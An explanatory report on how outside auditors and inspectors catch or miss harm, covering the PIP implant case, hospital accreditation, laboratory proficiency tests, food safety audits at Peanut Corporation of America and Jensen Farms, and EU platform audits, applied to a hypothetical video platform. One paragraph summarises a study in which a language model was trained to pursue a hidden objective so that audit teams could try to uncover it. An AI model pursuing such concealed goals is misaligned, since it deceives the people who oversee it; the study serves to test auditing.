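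In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the findings of fault in both cases. It also overturned the Versailles decision, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reports, and sent the open questions to an appeal court in Lyon, including the date from which TÜV had to pay. TÜV maintains that it acted diligently, and the criminal courts treated it as a victim of PIP's fraud.

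The rule that emerged can give auditors a reason not to check records. TÜV was liable largely because its auditors said they had checked PIP's purchases but missed what the records showed. An auditor who never opened those files might have been less likely to be held liable. A clear list of records that every auditor must check would remove this incentive.

The case suggests that an auditor of Vidlark could compare records the company keeps for different purposes. If Vidlark's exposure logs contain 900 million video views for a month in which it billed advertisers for a billion, some views are missing from the logs. An auditor can find such a gap without suspecting anyone of fraud.

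### The European reforms of 2017

Mezher (2017) notes in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the scandal heavily influenced the EU's revision of its device rules. Under the new regulation, notified bodies had to apply for designation again and meet stricter requirements. Experts from the European Commission and other member states joined the national authority in assessing them. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test a sample of devices. A lead auditor may not normally audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

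PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, so at least one of these visits would have taken place during it. A shorter fraud could still begin and end between two visits.

The reforms reduced the supply of assessors while giving each one more work. Jones Day described a "major bottleneck" as early as January 2019. Because of the pandemic, the EU postponed the regulation by a year from its planned start in May 2020. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications for certificates under the new rules and had issued 1,990, according to the European Commission. The next year, the EU gave makers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates, because hospitals risked running short of devices. Prescrire, a French medical journal, wrote after the Cour de cassation's 2023 rulings that the notified bodies' stronger powers would take several years to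 have an effect. A country that sets strict requirements for algorithm auditors before it has enough auditors can expect similar extensions, during which systems stay on the market under the old rules.

### Hospitals during inspection week

A surprise visit exposes things that take time to hide, such as barrels of gel, but may reveal less about things people can change as soon as the inspector walks in. The Joint Commission, the largest private accreditor of American hospitals, inspects them without notice every 18 to 36 months. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during those inspections with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. The data covered 1,984 hospitals and about 1.7 million admissions under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people.

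Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. Adjusting for differences between patients reduced the gap to 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). If inspections caused this gap, they prevented about 290 deaths among the 245,000 patients admitted in those weeks. The adjusted gap at major teaching hospitals was 0.38 points.

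Hospitals don't choose the week of an inspection, so the comparison is fairly convincing, although the confidence interval for the overall effect nearly includes zero. The researchers found no change in the other outcomes they measured, such as certain infections, so it is unclear what staff did differently. They suggest in Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny* that people may simply have paid closer attention.

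The improvement disappeared after the inspectors left, so they probably saw a somewhat better hospital than patients did in an ordinary week. Vidlark's moderators might also work more carefully with an auditor in the room, so an auditor would learn more from last month's logs than from watching them work.

American hospitals that want Medicare payments can pay a private accreditor or have a state agency inspect them. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-inspected ones to test whether private accreditation does more for patients than state inspection.

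| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, 6 types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' ratings, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings met the researchers' thresholds for statistical significance, and the ratings favoured the state-inspected hospitals. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its competitors.

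Hospitals choose their inspector, and the state-inspected ones were more often small and rural. Lam and colleagues adjusted for this, but other differences may remain. Porter reports in *Biased Against Accredited Hospitals?* that the Joint Commission accused them of methodological flaws. The comparison also includes no uninspected hospitals, so it can't show whether inspection helps. It does suggest that patients benefit little more when a hospital pays a private body to inspect it than when the state inspects it. One possible reason is that inspectors look mainly at staffing and procedures and less at patient outcomes.

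Other research is more favourable. The review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* counted 15 studies that found better clinical outcomes with accreditation and 5 that did not. Its evidence on death rates came from only two accreditation schemes. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared hospitals that used two different private accreditors on 24 outcomes and found a significant difference only in deaths from heart failure. With 24 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant difference.

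### Tests with known answers

Medical laboratories undergo proficiency testing, which could work for auditors too. An outside body sends a laboratory samples whose correct results are already known to that body, then compares the laboratory's results with them. American law requires this for all but the simplest medical tests. A laboratory typically receives five samples three times a year and must get at least four right, or all five when the test is for blood groups. It must test these samples the same way it tests patients' samples and may not send them to another laboratory.

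Laboratories often know which samples are tests, and they take more care with them. In *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone disguised test samples as patients' urine samples and had methadone clinics send them to 13 laboratories. On samples that contained cocaine, the laboratories' error rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The laboratories did much better when they knew they were being tested.

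A regulator could test Vidlark's auditor by handing over 20 sets of exposure logs, ten of them altered to break the 5% cap or to hide a group of badly affected teenagers. The regulator could then estimate how often the auditor catches a problem and how often it wrongly fails a sound firm. Ten altered sets would measure the catch rate only roughly, since an auditor who caught seven might have a true rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. If the auditor caught 70 out of 100, the range would narrow to between 60% and 79%.

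Researchers at Anthropic have run such a test for AI models. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. One model and four teams are too few to measure anyone's catch rate, but the test shows that an examiner can plant a fault in a complex system and know the right answer.

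Proficiency testing measures an auditor's skill, but not whether the auditor will report honestly on a paying client. A regulator could partly test honesty too by secretly arranging for a firm to hire the auditor and press for a clean report.

### A trial for a recommender

Vidlark could test a new ranking much as a drug company tests a drug. Before any user saw the new ranking, Vidlark would register the outcomes it planned to measure and the results that would stop the release. The regulator would choose some of the outcomes, since Vidlark might otherwise pick ones it had already checked. Vidlark would then give the new ranking to a random 1% of teenage accounts and compare them with an equal number that kept the old one. If the results stayed within the registered limits, Vidlark would expand the trial to 10% and then release the new ranking to everyone. An auditor would verify that the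 assignment was random and recalculate the results from the logs.

Comparing teenagers with and without the new ranking would quickly reveal a change in what they see, but detecting rare harms would require far more people. Suppose that 5 in 10,000 teenagers a month ask for help with an eating disorder through the app, and the new ranking raises this to 6. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, Vidlark would need about 860,000 teenagers in each group. With 100,000 in each group, it could reliably detect only a rise to about 8 in 10,000. A large platform could run a trial that large, though few drug companies could afford to. But the early stages of a release would include too few people to rule out serious harm.

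Vidlark would therefore have to keep checking for harm after the release. It could leave a small random group of users on the old ranking for a year, which would show slow effects that a two-week trial misses. Parents, doctors and schools could report suspected harm to Vidlark and the regulator at the same time, and the regulator could set a deadline for investigating serious cases. As with Vioxx, reports alone would do little to show whether the product caused the harm, because many teenagers develop eating disorders without ever using Vidlark.

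Patients in a drug trial normally give their consent. In 2012 Facebook changed the emotional tone of the posts that almost 700,000 users saw, to test whether this affected what they posted. Many people objected when they read about it two years later. Platforms run experiments all the time for commercial reasons, so a trial that looks for harm isn't obviously worse. But a regulator that orders such a trial on teenagers should have someone review the ethics first.

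### Tutt's "FDA for algorithms"

The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a regulator along these lines in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). The federal agency would classify algorithms by how predictable and explainable they are and how much harm they could do. It would only set standards or require disclosure for many of them. Makers of the most dangerous algorithms would have to prove in trials that their products were safe and effective before selling them.

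Tutt argues that courts would struggle to do this work after the fact, because victims may not notice that an algorithm harmed them or be able to show who was at fault. A single agency could also build expertise that dozens of state regulators would each lack. The usual objection is that approval delays useful products and that agencies tend to be too cautious, because officials and the press blame them for harmful approvals but seldom for slow ones. Tutt's classes limit this problem, since most algorithms would never need approval. However, the main disputes would then be over classification, because a company could avoid a trial of its product by persuading the agency that the product was simple.

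The FDA has the power to demand trials, but Raji and colleagues note that for medical devices that use AI, it has largely relied on companies' own benchmarks, run on limited data from the past. In the study they cite, 126 of 130 devices had undergone only tests of this kind.

*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine auditing systems, including the approval of medical software. Public bodies tended to be more involved where risks were severe and uncertain and where checking was costly. For advanced AI, the paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety tests that need access to a model's internals, and it estimates that this could require hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction the size of the United States. The case studies describe who does the auditing in each industry but do not measure how well it works.

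### Where the comparison with drugs fails

A drug stays the same for decades, so evidence from its trials remains relevant. Vidlark, however, may retrain its recommender every day, and Brundage and colleagues warn that findings about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Requiring a three-month trial for every update would stop Vidlark from releasing fixes as well as faulty updates.

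The FDA has a partial answer for medical devices. Since 2022, American law has let it approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The company describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them, and can then make them without applying again. A regulator could approve routine retraining at Vidlark in the same way and require full trials only for a new ranking objective. This works only for changes the company can foresee, and someone has to check that the company follows the plan.

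The harms are also harder to define. Drug trials often count outcomes that few people dispute, such as deaths or heart attacks. Researchers disagree about how much social media contributes to eating disorders, and people disagree about whether a feed that makes a teenager unhappy counts as harm. Vidlark's trial would probably measure the share of dieting videos as a substitute for harm.

In medicine, improving a substitute measure has sometimes harmed patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably assuming that this would save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took either of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. A ranking that shows fewer dieting videos could likewise do more harm, for example if it replaced them with clips that mock fat people.

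Researchers can also vary the dose of a drug to see whether higher doses do more harm. Vidlark shows the most dieting videos to the teenagers who linger on them, so the dose depends on the user, and the teenagers with the highest doses may have been unwell already. Random assignment partly solves this, because a trial can compare everyone on the new ranking with everyone on the old one, whatever they watched. That comparison gives only an average, so the registered outcomes would have to include separate results for the worst-affected users. Teenagers also send each other videos, so some of what the new ranking promotes would reach the comparison group and make the difference look smaller than it is. Vidlark could reduce this problem by assigning whole schools or towns to one ranking, but the trial would then need many more users for the same precision.

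## What food safety inspection shows

Government inspectors and private auditors may visit the same American food company. The FDA oversees most food, the Department of Agriculture inspects meat and poultry, and state and local officials inspect restaurants and carry out some of the FDA's visits under contract. Private auditors serve the companies that buy and sell food. A supermarket that can't visit all its suppliers may ask them for audit certificates, and the supplier usually hires and pays the auditor. Some buyers send their own staff instead of relying on a certificate.

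Public inspectors can't visit every food facility. The FDA's *Food Safety Modernization Act Voluntary Qualified Importer Program User Fee Rate* (2025) reports 7,851 domestic inspections by the agency's food and veterinary programmes in the 2024 fiscal year, and 487 inspection trips abroad. Private audits are therefore often the only recent outside evidence a buyer has.

### Checking the process as well as the product

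A company that tests its finished food for bacteria and sells whatever passes can miss rare contamination. If one jar of peanut butter in 1,000 contains salmonella, a laboratory that tests 60 jars has a 94% chance of finding nothing. It would have to test about 3,000 jars for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one, and nobody can sell a jar after a laboratory has opened it.

In the 1960s, the food company Pillsbury ran into this problem while making food for astronauts, because testing enough food to be confident in a batch would have used up much of it. With NASA and the US Army, it developed a system called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). Under HACCP, a company lists what could go wrong at each stage of production and identifies the critical control points, which are the steps where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to a safe level. For each of these steps,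 it sets a measurable limit, monitors whether the limit is met, and decides in advance what to do if it isn't. It also checks that the whole plan works and keeps records.

For peanut butter, the main critical control point is roasting. Raw peanuts can carry salmonella, and grinding them doesn't kill it. The company determines by experiment how hot and how long it must roast them, records the temperature and time for each batch, and holds back any batch that falls short. It also has to keep roasted peanuts away from raw ones, leaks and animals, because nothing later in the process will kill new bacteria. An auditor can check a year of roaster records in a day, which covers far more batches than testing jars would. Product tests still help show whether the plan works.

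By 2008, American rules required HACCP plans for seafood, juice, meat and poultry, but not for peanut butter.

### Peanut Corporation of America

Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) accounted for at most 2.5% of the industry's peanut purchases, but many larger companies used its peanut butter and paste in their own products. *2008-2009 Salmonella Outbreak Linked to Peanut Butter* (2009), a summary by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that 714 people in 46 states fell ill and that the infection may have contributed to nine deaths. Half of the patients were 16 or younger. Other companies recalled more than 3,900 products, and losses probably exceeded a billion dollars, according to Food Safety News' *Meaningful Outbreak 5 PCA Peanut Butter Salmonella Outbreak*.

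PCA itself hired AIB International, its private inspector, according to Medical Xpress' *Private inspections of food companies seen as weak* (2009). In March 2008, AIB gave PCA's plant in Blakely, Georgia, 910 points out of 1,000, a "superior" rating. A month later, another auditing company gave the plant 91 out of 100, according to the trade magazine Food Engineering. AIB also rated PCA's plant in Plainview, Texas, superior that year (Supermarket News).

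AIB's audit covered general manufacturing practices and did not require the auditor to test for salmonella. Michael Moss and Andrew Martin reported in the *New York Times* (*Food Problems Elude Private Inspectors*, 2009) that the auditor was an expert in fresh produce and didn't know that peanuts readily carry salmonella. He did notice that the technical manager had left and that the head of cleaning had taken over the job.

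Seven tests at PCA found salmonella early in 2008. Food Engineering reports that the company shipped the product after new tests came back negative. Those negative results were weak evidence that the product was safe, since a second sample of 60 jars from the batch in the example would also have a 94% chance of missing the contamination. FDA investigators found that PCA had sometimes shipped without waiting for results (Just Food's *PCA did not wait for salmonella test results*).

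Kellogg, which bought PCA's paste for its crackers, said that the audit included reviewing the plant's test results. After the outbreak, Kellogg was still trying to find out whether the auditor had reviewed them, according to the food industry blog Perishable Pundit. PCA had also sent Kellogg written results that showed no salmonella. Prosecutors later proved that PCA had falsified some of its test certificates, and in 2015 a judge sentenced its former president, Stewart Parnell, to 28 years in prison.

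An honest auditor can miss a fraud, but some of PCA's problems were easy to see. CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009) reports that Nestlé sent its own auditors to Blakely in 2002 and Plainview in 2006. At Blakely they found rodent droppings, insects and no plan for hazards such as salmonella, and at Plainview they found similar problems. Nestlé refused to buy from PCA. Conditions may have changed by 2008, but Nestlé's auditors had a good reason to be strict, because Nestlé would have had to recall any contaminated chocolate. An earlier third-party audit had also recorded that the Blakely plant had no critical control points, so any buyer who read beyond the score could have seen that PCA had no plan to kill salmonella.

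Public inspectors did little better. Georgia officials had visited Blakely on the FDA's behalf and reported only minor violations. The law didn't require PCA to show them its test results. Georgia changed the law in 2009, and food plants there must now report a positive test for contamination within 24 hours.

Public health laboratories discovered the outbreak by comparing the DNA of bacteria from patients across the country. In November 2008, CDC staff noticed 13 infections in 12 states with the same unusual DNA pattern. Interviews with patients and tests on food led investigators to an open container of peanut butter in Minnesota, and then to Blakely.

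### Jensen Farms

At Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower in Colorado, the auditor recorded a dangerous fault but passed the farm anyway. In 2011, Listeria from the farm's melons infected 147 people in 28 states. CDC's *2011 Outbreak of Listeria Infections Linked to Whole Cantaloupes from Jensen Farms* (2012) reports 33 deaths and one miscarriage. Most of the patients were over 60.

The cantaloupe farm had hired the auditing company Primus Labs, which subcontracted the work to Bio Food Safety, according to Gaffney's *Congress Slams Third-party Food Facility Audits* (2012). Bio Food Safety scored the farm at 95% in August 2010 and 96% in July 2011, both "superior". *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (CIDRAP News, 2012), which summarises a House of Representatives committee's investigation, lists faults that the auditors had classed as major, such as a lack of hot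 water for washing hands.

In 2010 the farm washed its melons in chlorinated water. By the second audit it had stopped adding chlorine, and the auditor noted that nothing in the water killed bacteria. The FDA later named this and the washing equipment as the two probable causes of the contamination.

Farms lost points in the audit for breaking FDA regulations but not for ignoring FDA guidance, and the agency had issued only draft guidance on melons. Bio Food Safety's president told the committee that "guidelines are opinions" while "regulations are law". The president of Primus said that pushing clients beyond the industry's baseline would make his company "a rogue element". He had a point, because buyers can't compare suppliers if each auditor adds its own requirements. But Salon's *Food Facility Audits Largely Ignore FDA Guidance* (2012) notes that retailers often rely on such audits to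 make sure food is safe. Few of them would guess that "superior" meant only that a farm met the baseline.

A percentage score also lets many small successes offset a deadly fault. On a checklist of 100 items worth a point each, a farm that does everything right except disinfect its water scores 99%. Under HACCP, a missing control at a critical point makes the whole process unacceptable, even if everything else is done correctly.

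Swabs might have revealed the contamination. In September 2011 the FDA found listeria in 13 of 39 samples from the farm. If a third of all surfaces and melons had carried it at the time of the audit, five random samples would have had an 87% chance of including at least one positive. There may have been less listeria in July, when the audit took place, but the auditor had no instructions to test for it. Primus and the FDA told the committee that retailers would now require auditors to take such samples.

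Bio Food Safety had also influenced the choice of equipment. When the farm's owners asked in 2010 how to make their operation safer, the company's president suggested replacing a cooler that recirculated water. Recirculated water was a reasonable concern, but the owners, who also took advice from an equipment broker, bought a used potato-washing machine that was difficult to clean. A year later, Bio Food Safety audited the operation, including the change made partly on its advice.

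### Accredited auditors for imported food

Congress passed the Food Safety Modernization Act after the peanut outbreak and a few months before the one at Jensen Farms. The Act extended the requirement for written hazard plans to most food plants and required the FDA to set up a programme for third-party auditors. FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Accredited Third-Party Certification* describes the resulting rule, which the agency completed in November 2015. The programme is voluntary and covers only foreign suppliers, so it wouldn't have applied to the audits of PCA or Jensen Farms.

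The FDA recognises accreditation bodies, which may be private organisations or foreign governments. These bodies accredit certifiers, who audit farms and factories abroad. Unlike the usual accreditation chain, this one has a regulator at the top that can audit certified suppliers itself, at any time and without warning (CustomsMobile's *How and when will FDA monitor eligible entities*). Raji and colleagues note that the FDA can also withdraw a certifier's accreditation if food from a supplier it certified causes an outbreak.

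Certifiers must arrive unannounced, though they may ask for the supplier's operating schedule for the next 30 days to avoid visiting when the plant is closed. They can see any relevant records or part of the site, and must send samples to an accredited laboratory. Jensen Farms received its 96% score without having to fix faults first, but under these rules a certifier must verify that the supplier has fixed any faults it found before issuing a certificate, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

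An accredited certifier must also tell the FDA immediately if it discovers a condition that could cause or contribute to a serious risk to public health. According to the rule's text on FindLaw, this duty applies both to regulatory audits, which determine whether the certifier issues a certificate, and to consultative audits, which help the supplier prepare and produce results for internal use. A supplier therefore can't pay for a confidential warning and then ignore it. But the duty depends on the auditor recognising the danger. The auditor at Jensen Farms saw that the water contained no disinfectant and still gave the farm 96%, so he might not have reported it.

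Few companies seem to have used the programme. The FDA recognised the first accreditation body in January 2018, and the first certifier was accredited that August, according to Food Safety Magazine's *First Certification Body Accredited Under FDA’s Third-Party Program*. The main reason to get a certificate is that a second voluntary scheme gives importers faster entry for food from certified suppliers. For the year from October 2025, the FDA expected at most seven returning importers and two new ones in that scheme, each paying $9,620. The agency can also demand certificates for particular risky foods. Both schemes were still running in July 2026 (FDA, 2026).

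Nine is a tiny number of importers for a country that imports as much food as the United States, though they may buy from many more certified suppliers. The duty to report is probably one reason. A foreign factory that hires an accredited certifier risks trouble with the FDA, and the reward, faster entry at the border, is modest. An ordinary private audit satisfies most buyers without that risk.

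### Restaurant grades

Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have received hygiene grades to post in their windows. An inspection score of 90 or more earns an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated that the grades reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. Inspection scores also rose, and restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to their hygiene. The study became a standard example of how a simple disclosure can protect the public.

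Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader repeated the analysis with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) and did not confirm the effect on illness. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before grading began, so hospital admissions were likely to fall even without it. Other southern counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent benefit.

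King County, which includes Seattle, later introduced its own restaurant ratings area by area in random order. Handan-Nader, Ho and Becky Elias reported in *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (2020) that the ratings had no appreciable effect on food-borne illness, hospital admissions or the way restaurants handled food. Because the order was random, this is the best available evidence on illness. Results on compliance are more mixed. Raji and colleagues cite a Berlin study that found restaurants and other food businesses followed the rules better when inspectors had to publish their results.

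Restaurant grades help diners only if they distinguish clean restaurants from dirty ones. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places. In San Diego, almost every restaurant had an A. New York's inspectors gave a wider range of scores, but a restaurant's score at one inspection poorly predicted its score at the next. Grading also shifted inspectors' time away from more serious hazards and toward repeat visits and disputes over grades.

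### Why inspectors disagree

Some of the variation in scores comes from the inspectors and their schedules. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel analysed about 12,000 food safety inspections in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey. Inspectors recorded roughly 4% fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day, and about 5% fewer when a visit was likely to make them finish late. They recorded more violations if the previous place they visited had done badly.

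Ibanez and Toffel estimated that inspectors would record 11% more violations if managers could remove the effects of fatigue and late finishes and double the effect of a bad previous visit. They extrapolated this figure from ordinary schedules, and nobody has tested it by changing the schedules. But some remedies are inexpensive, such as limiting the hours an inspector spends on site each day or sending inspectors to the riskiest places first.

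Ho tested a different remedy in a randomised trial with King County's health department, described in *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017). Half of the food inspectors spent about four months visiting some restaurants in pairs. The two inspectors saw the same kitchen, recorded violations separately, then discussed their differences. They disagreed about how to apply the health code 60% of the time.

The department used these disagreements to identify the rules that confused people, and wrote guidance on them. The trial then compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of both groups carried out alone. Inspectors in the peer review group found 17% to 19% more violations than the others, and their results appeared to vary less from one inspector to another. The trial did not measure illness, so it doesn't show whether finding more violations meant fewer sick customers. King County nevertheless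 made peer review a standard practice.

### What an algorithm auditor could borrow

The duty to report danger would transfer easily. If Vidlark's auditor discovered that a broken filter was sending fasting instructions to thousands of 13-year-olds, the regulator would need to know that day, months before the final report, and no confidentiality agreement should prevent the auditor from reporting it. Experience with imported food suggests that every auditor of large platforms should have the same duty, because firms that can choose an auditor without it probably will. The law would also have to define a serious risk clearly, because if the definition is vague, cautious auditors will report every fault and lenient ones will report nothing.

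Process checks could work at Vidlark too. The company could treat the filter between its ranking model and teenagers' feeds as a critical control point. Every hour, software would send 100 known dieting clips through the filter. If the filter caught fewer than 95, the app would return to the last version that had passed. The auditor would read the hourly results for the whole year, check what Vidlark did after each failure, and try some clips of its own. These checks would cover every retrained version of the model, whereas an annual test of the feed covers only one. A good score for staff training couldn't make up for a filter that failed for a week.

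Auditors of algorithms could also calibrate their judgements as King County's inspectors did. Suppose two auditors watch the same 1,000 clips from teenagers' feeds, and each labels 40 as dieting videos. Both would report a rate of 4%, under Vidlark's 5% cap. Yet they might agree on 950 of the 1,000 clips and have only 15 dieting videos in common, with each flagging 25 that the other had let through. Their totals would match even though they were applying different definitions.

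The auditors could then discuss the 50 disputed clips and write a clearer definition. They should also watch the clips in random order, so that tiredness doesn't make them more lenient towards whichever group of teenagers comes last. Agreement wouldn't prove them right, though, because both could miss the same harmful clips.

### Harms without a laboratory test

Food inspectors know which organisms they are looking for, and a laboratory can usually determine whether a sample contains them. At Jensen Farms, investigators found matching listeria in patients, in melons and on the packing equipment. About 800 Americans have a confirmed listeria infection each year, so without those matches, many of the outbreak's 147 cases would have been hard to distinguish from other infections. An eating disorder leaves no such trace of its cause. If Vidlark made 147 teenagers ill in 28 states, their doctors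 would have no test to distinguish them from the many others who became ill for different reasons. Even a randomised trial of the ranking could show only that there were extra cases, without identifying them.

The critical limits would also have a weaker basis. A peanut processor can measure how many bacteria survive at each roasting temperature and choose a safe temperature. Vidlark has no similar data linking the share of dieting videos in a feed to the risk of illness, so it would have to use judgement to set its 5% cap or a rule that the filter must catch 95 clips out of 100.

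Salmonella in peanut butter is dangerous whoever eats it, but a video about losing weight may harm one teenager, bore another and help a third whose doctor has recommended a diet. An auditor therefore has to consider who saw the video and how often, not just its content. A peanut butter maker loses nothing of value by killing bacteria, whereas removing everything that might hurt somebody would also remove lawful speech and advice given by people who have recovered from eating disorders.

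A few online harms do resemble contamination. Platforms compare uploads with databases of digital fingerprints from known images of child sexual abuse. The material is illegal whoever sees it, and a match is strong evidence that an upload contains it. An auditor could upload harmless files whose fingerprints are in a test database and count how many the platform catches, much as a food auditor might check a metal detector by sending a piece of steel down the production line. The fingerprints identify only images that someone has already reported, so new ones would get through.

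## What required audits of platforms and hiring tools have found

Since 2023, two laws have required companies to have some of their algorithms audited every year. The European Union's Digital Services Act applies to the largest online platforms and search engines. New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Under both laws, the audited company or its supplier chooses the auditor and pays for the work.

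### How a European platform audit works

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires each very large platform to commission an audit at its own expense at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform meets all its duties under the Act, from answering people who report illegal content to assessing risks to children, and follows any codes of conduct the platform has signed under the Act. The platform must give the auditor access to its premises and all relevant data, and answer the auditor's questions.

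The Act requires auditors to have proven expertise in risk management, technical competence and professional ethics, but they need no licence or accreditation. An auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. The platform can still replace an auditor it dislikes, as plants in Gujarat could under the old rules.

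The European Commission adopted a delegated regulation in October 2023 that fills in the details and requires reasonable assurance. The auditor gives each obligation a separate conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. "Positive with comments" means the platform complied but the auditor recommends improvements. An auditor who can't get enough evidence may decline to reach a conclusion, which accountants call a disclaimer of opinion.

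A platform whose audit report is less than fully positive has one month to write an implementation report, which must say what the platform has done about each recommendation or justify doing something else. The platform publishes both reports within three months of receiving the audit and may remove confidential passages.

### What the Act requires of recommenders

Article 27 requires a platform to explain in plain language the main parameters of its recommender, including which criteria matter most and why. If the platform offers several ways of ranking, it must let users switch between them easily. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, so a Vidlark user could choose a feed that ignores what she has watched.

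Vidlark could meet both duties by disclosing that it ranks videos by expected watch time and providing a working switch, and still send dieting videos to teenagers.

Articles 34 and 35 contain the duties about harm. Article 34 requires a platform to assess its systemic risks every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. These risks include illegal content, damage to elections, and harm to minors or to people's mental health. The platform must consider how its recommender contributes to them. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks the platform finds, which can include changing the recommender. Neither article sets a numerical limit like Vidlark's 5% cap.

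### How one breach makes a whole audit negative

Under the delegated regulation, a negative conclusion on one obligation makes the overall audit opinion negative. Suppose a video platform complies with 79 of its 80 obligations but is often late in telling people what it decided about the videos they reported. It receives a negative overall opinion, as would a platform that failed 40 obligations.

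If a platform had an independent 1% chance of failing each of 80 obligations, it would have a 55% chance of a negative overall opinion. If the chance of failing each were 6%, that figure would be above 99%. A negative overall opinion is therefore little guide to how serious a platform's failings are, and readers have to look at the individual obligations.

### The rounds of 2024 and 2025

Platforms published their first audits in late 2024 and their second a year later. The figures below come from a comparison of both rounds by KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that audits some of the platforms, in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

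| Result | Late 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

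Stripchat, a pornography site, received the only fully positive report in 2025. Temu and XNXX had not published an audit by December of that year.

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round under the Digital Services Act. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, which specialises in assessing AI, audited Wikipedia. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025), the 17 audits followed ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard, while the reports on X and Wikipedia did not make clear which standard the auditors had used.

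KPMG describes the change between the rounds as a steady improvement. Platforms fixed some problems, such as missing information in their public ad archives. But the percentages for individual obligations exclude cases where the auditor declined to give a conclusion. If an auditor fails a platform on an obligation one year and declines to give a conclusion the next, the share of negative results falls even if the platform has changed nothing.

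Differences in method also distort comparisons between platforms. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024, but it had the largest share of them in 2025. Its auditor gave one opinion per article of the Act, and KPMG counted that opinion again for every obligation within the article, so a single failure could count several times. X had no negative conclusions in 2025 but still received a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many open investigations into it. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason.

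The results also vary a great deal between obligations. These are KPMG's figures for 2025:

| Obligation | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the recommender's main parameters (Article 27) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Offer a feed without profiling (Article 38) | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
| Protect minors' privacy, safety and security (Article 28) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
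| Identify and assess systemic risks (Article 34) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks (Article 35) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Tell people what happened to their reports of illegal content (Article 16) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

The duty platforms failed most often is one of the easiest to check, since an auditor can look up whether and when a notice went out. Risk assessments are much harder to fail because nobody has defined what a good one contains. Auditors asked for better documentation and for platforms to tie their measures against risk to measurable controls. The Commission has also concentrated on systemic risk, which ranked first among the topics in its formal requests to platforms for information, followed by recommenders.

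### The 2026 round

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described the first of the 2026 reports on 1 December, when some were still missing. Most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, but they give auditors something more definite than the Act's call for "appropriate and proportionate" measures. For example, they don't accept a user's own statement of age as sufficient proof.

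Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI Consulting, which Pornhub pays to audit it, rejected the argument and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

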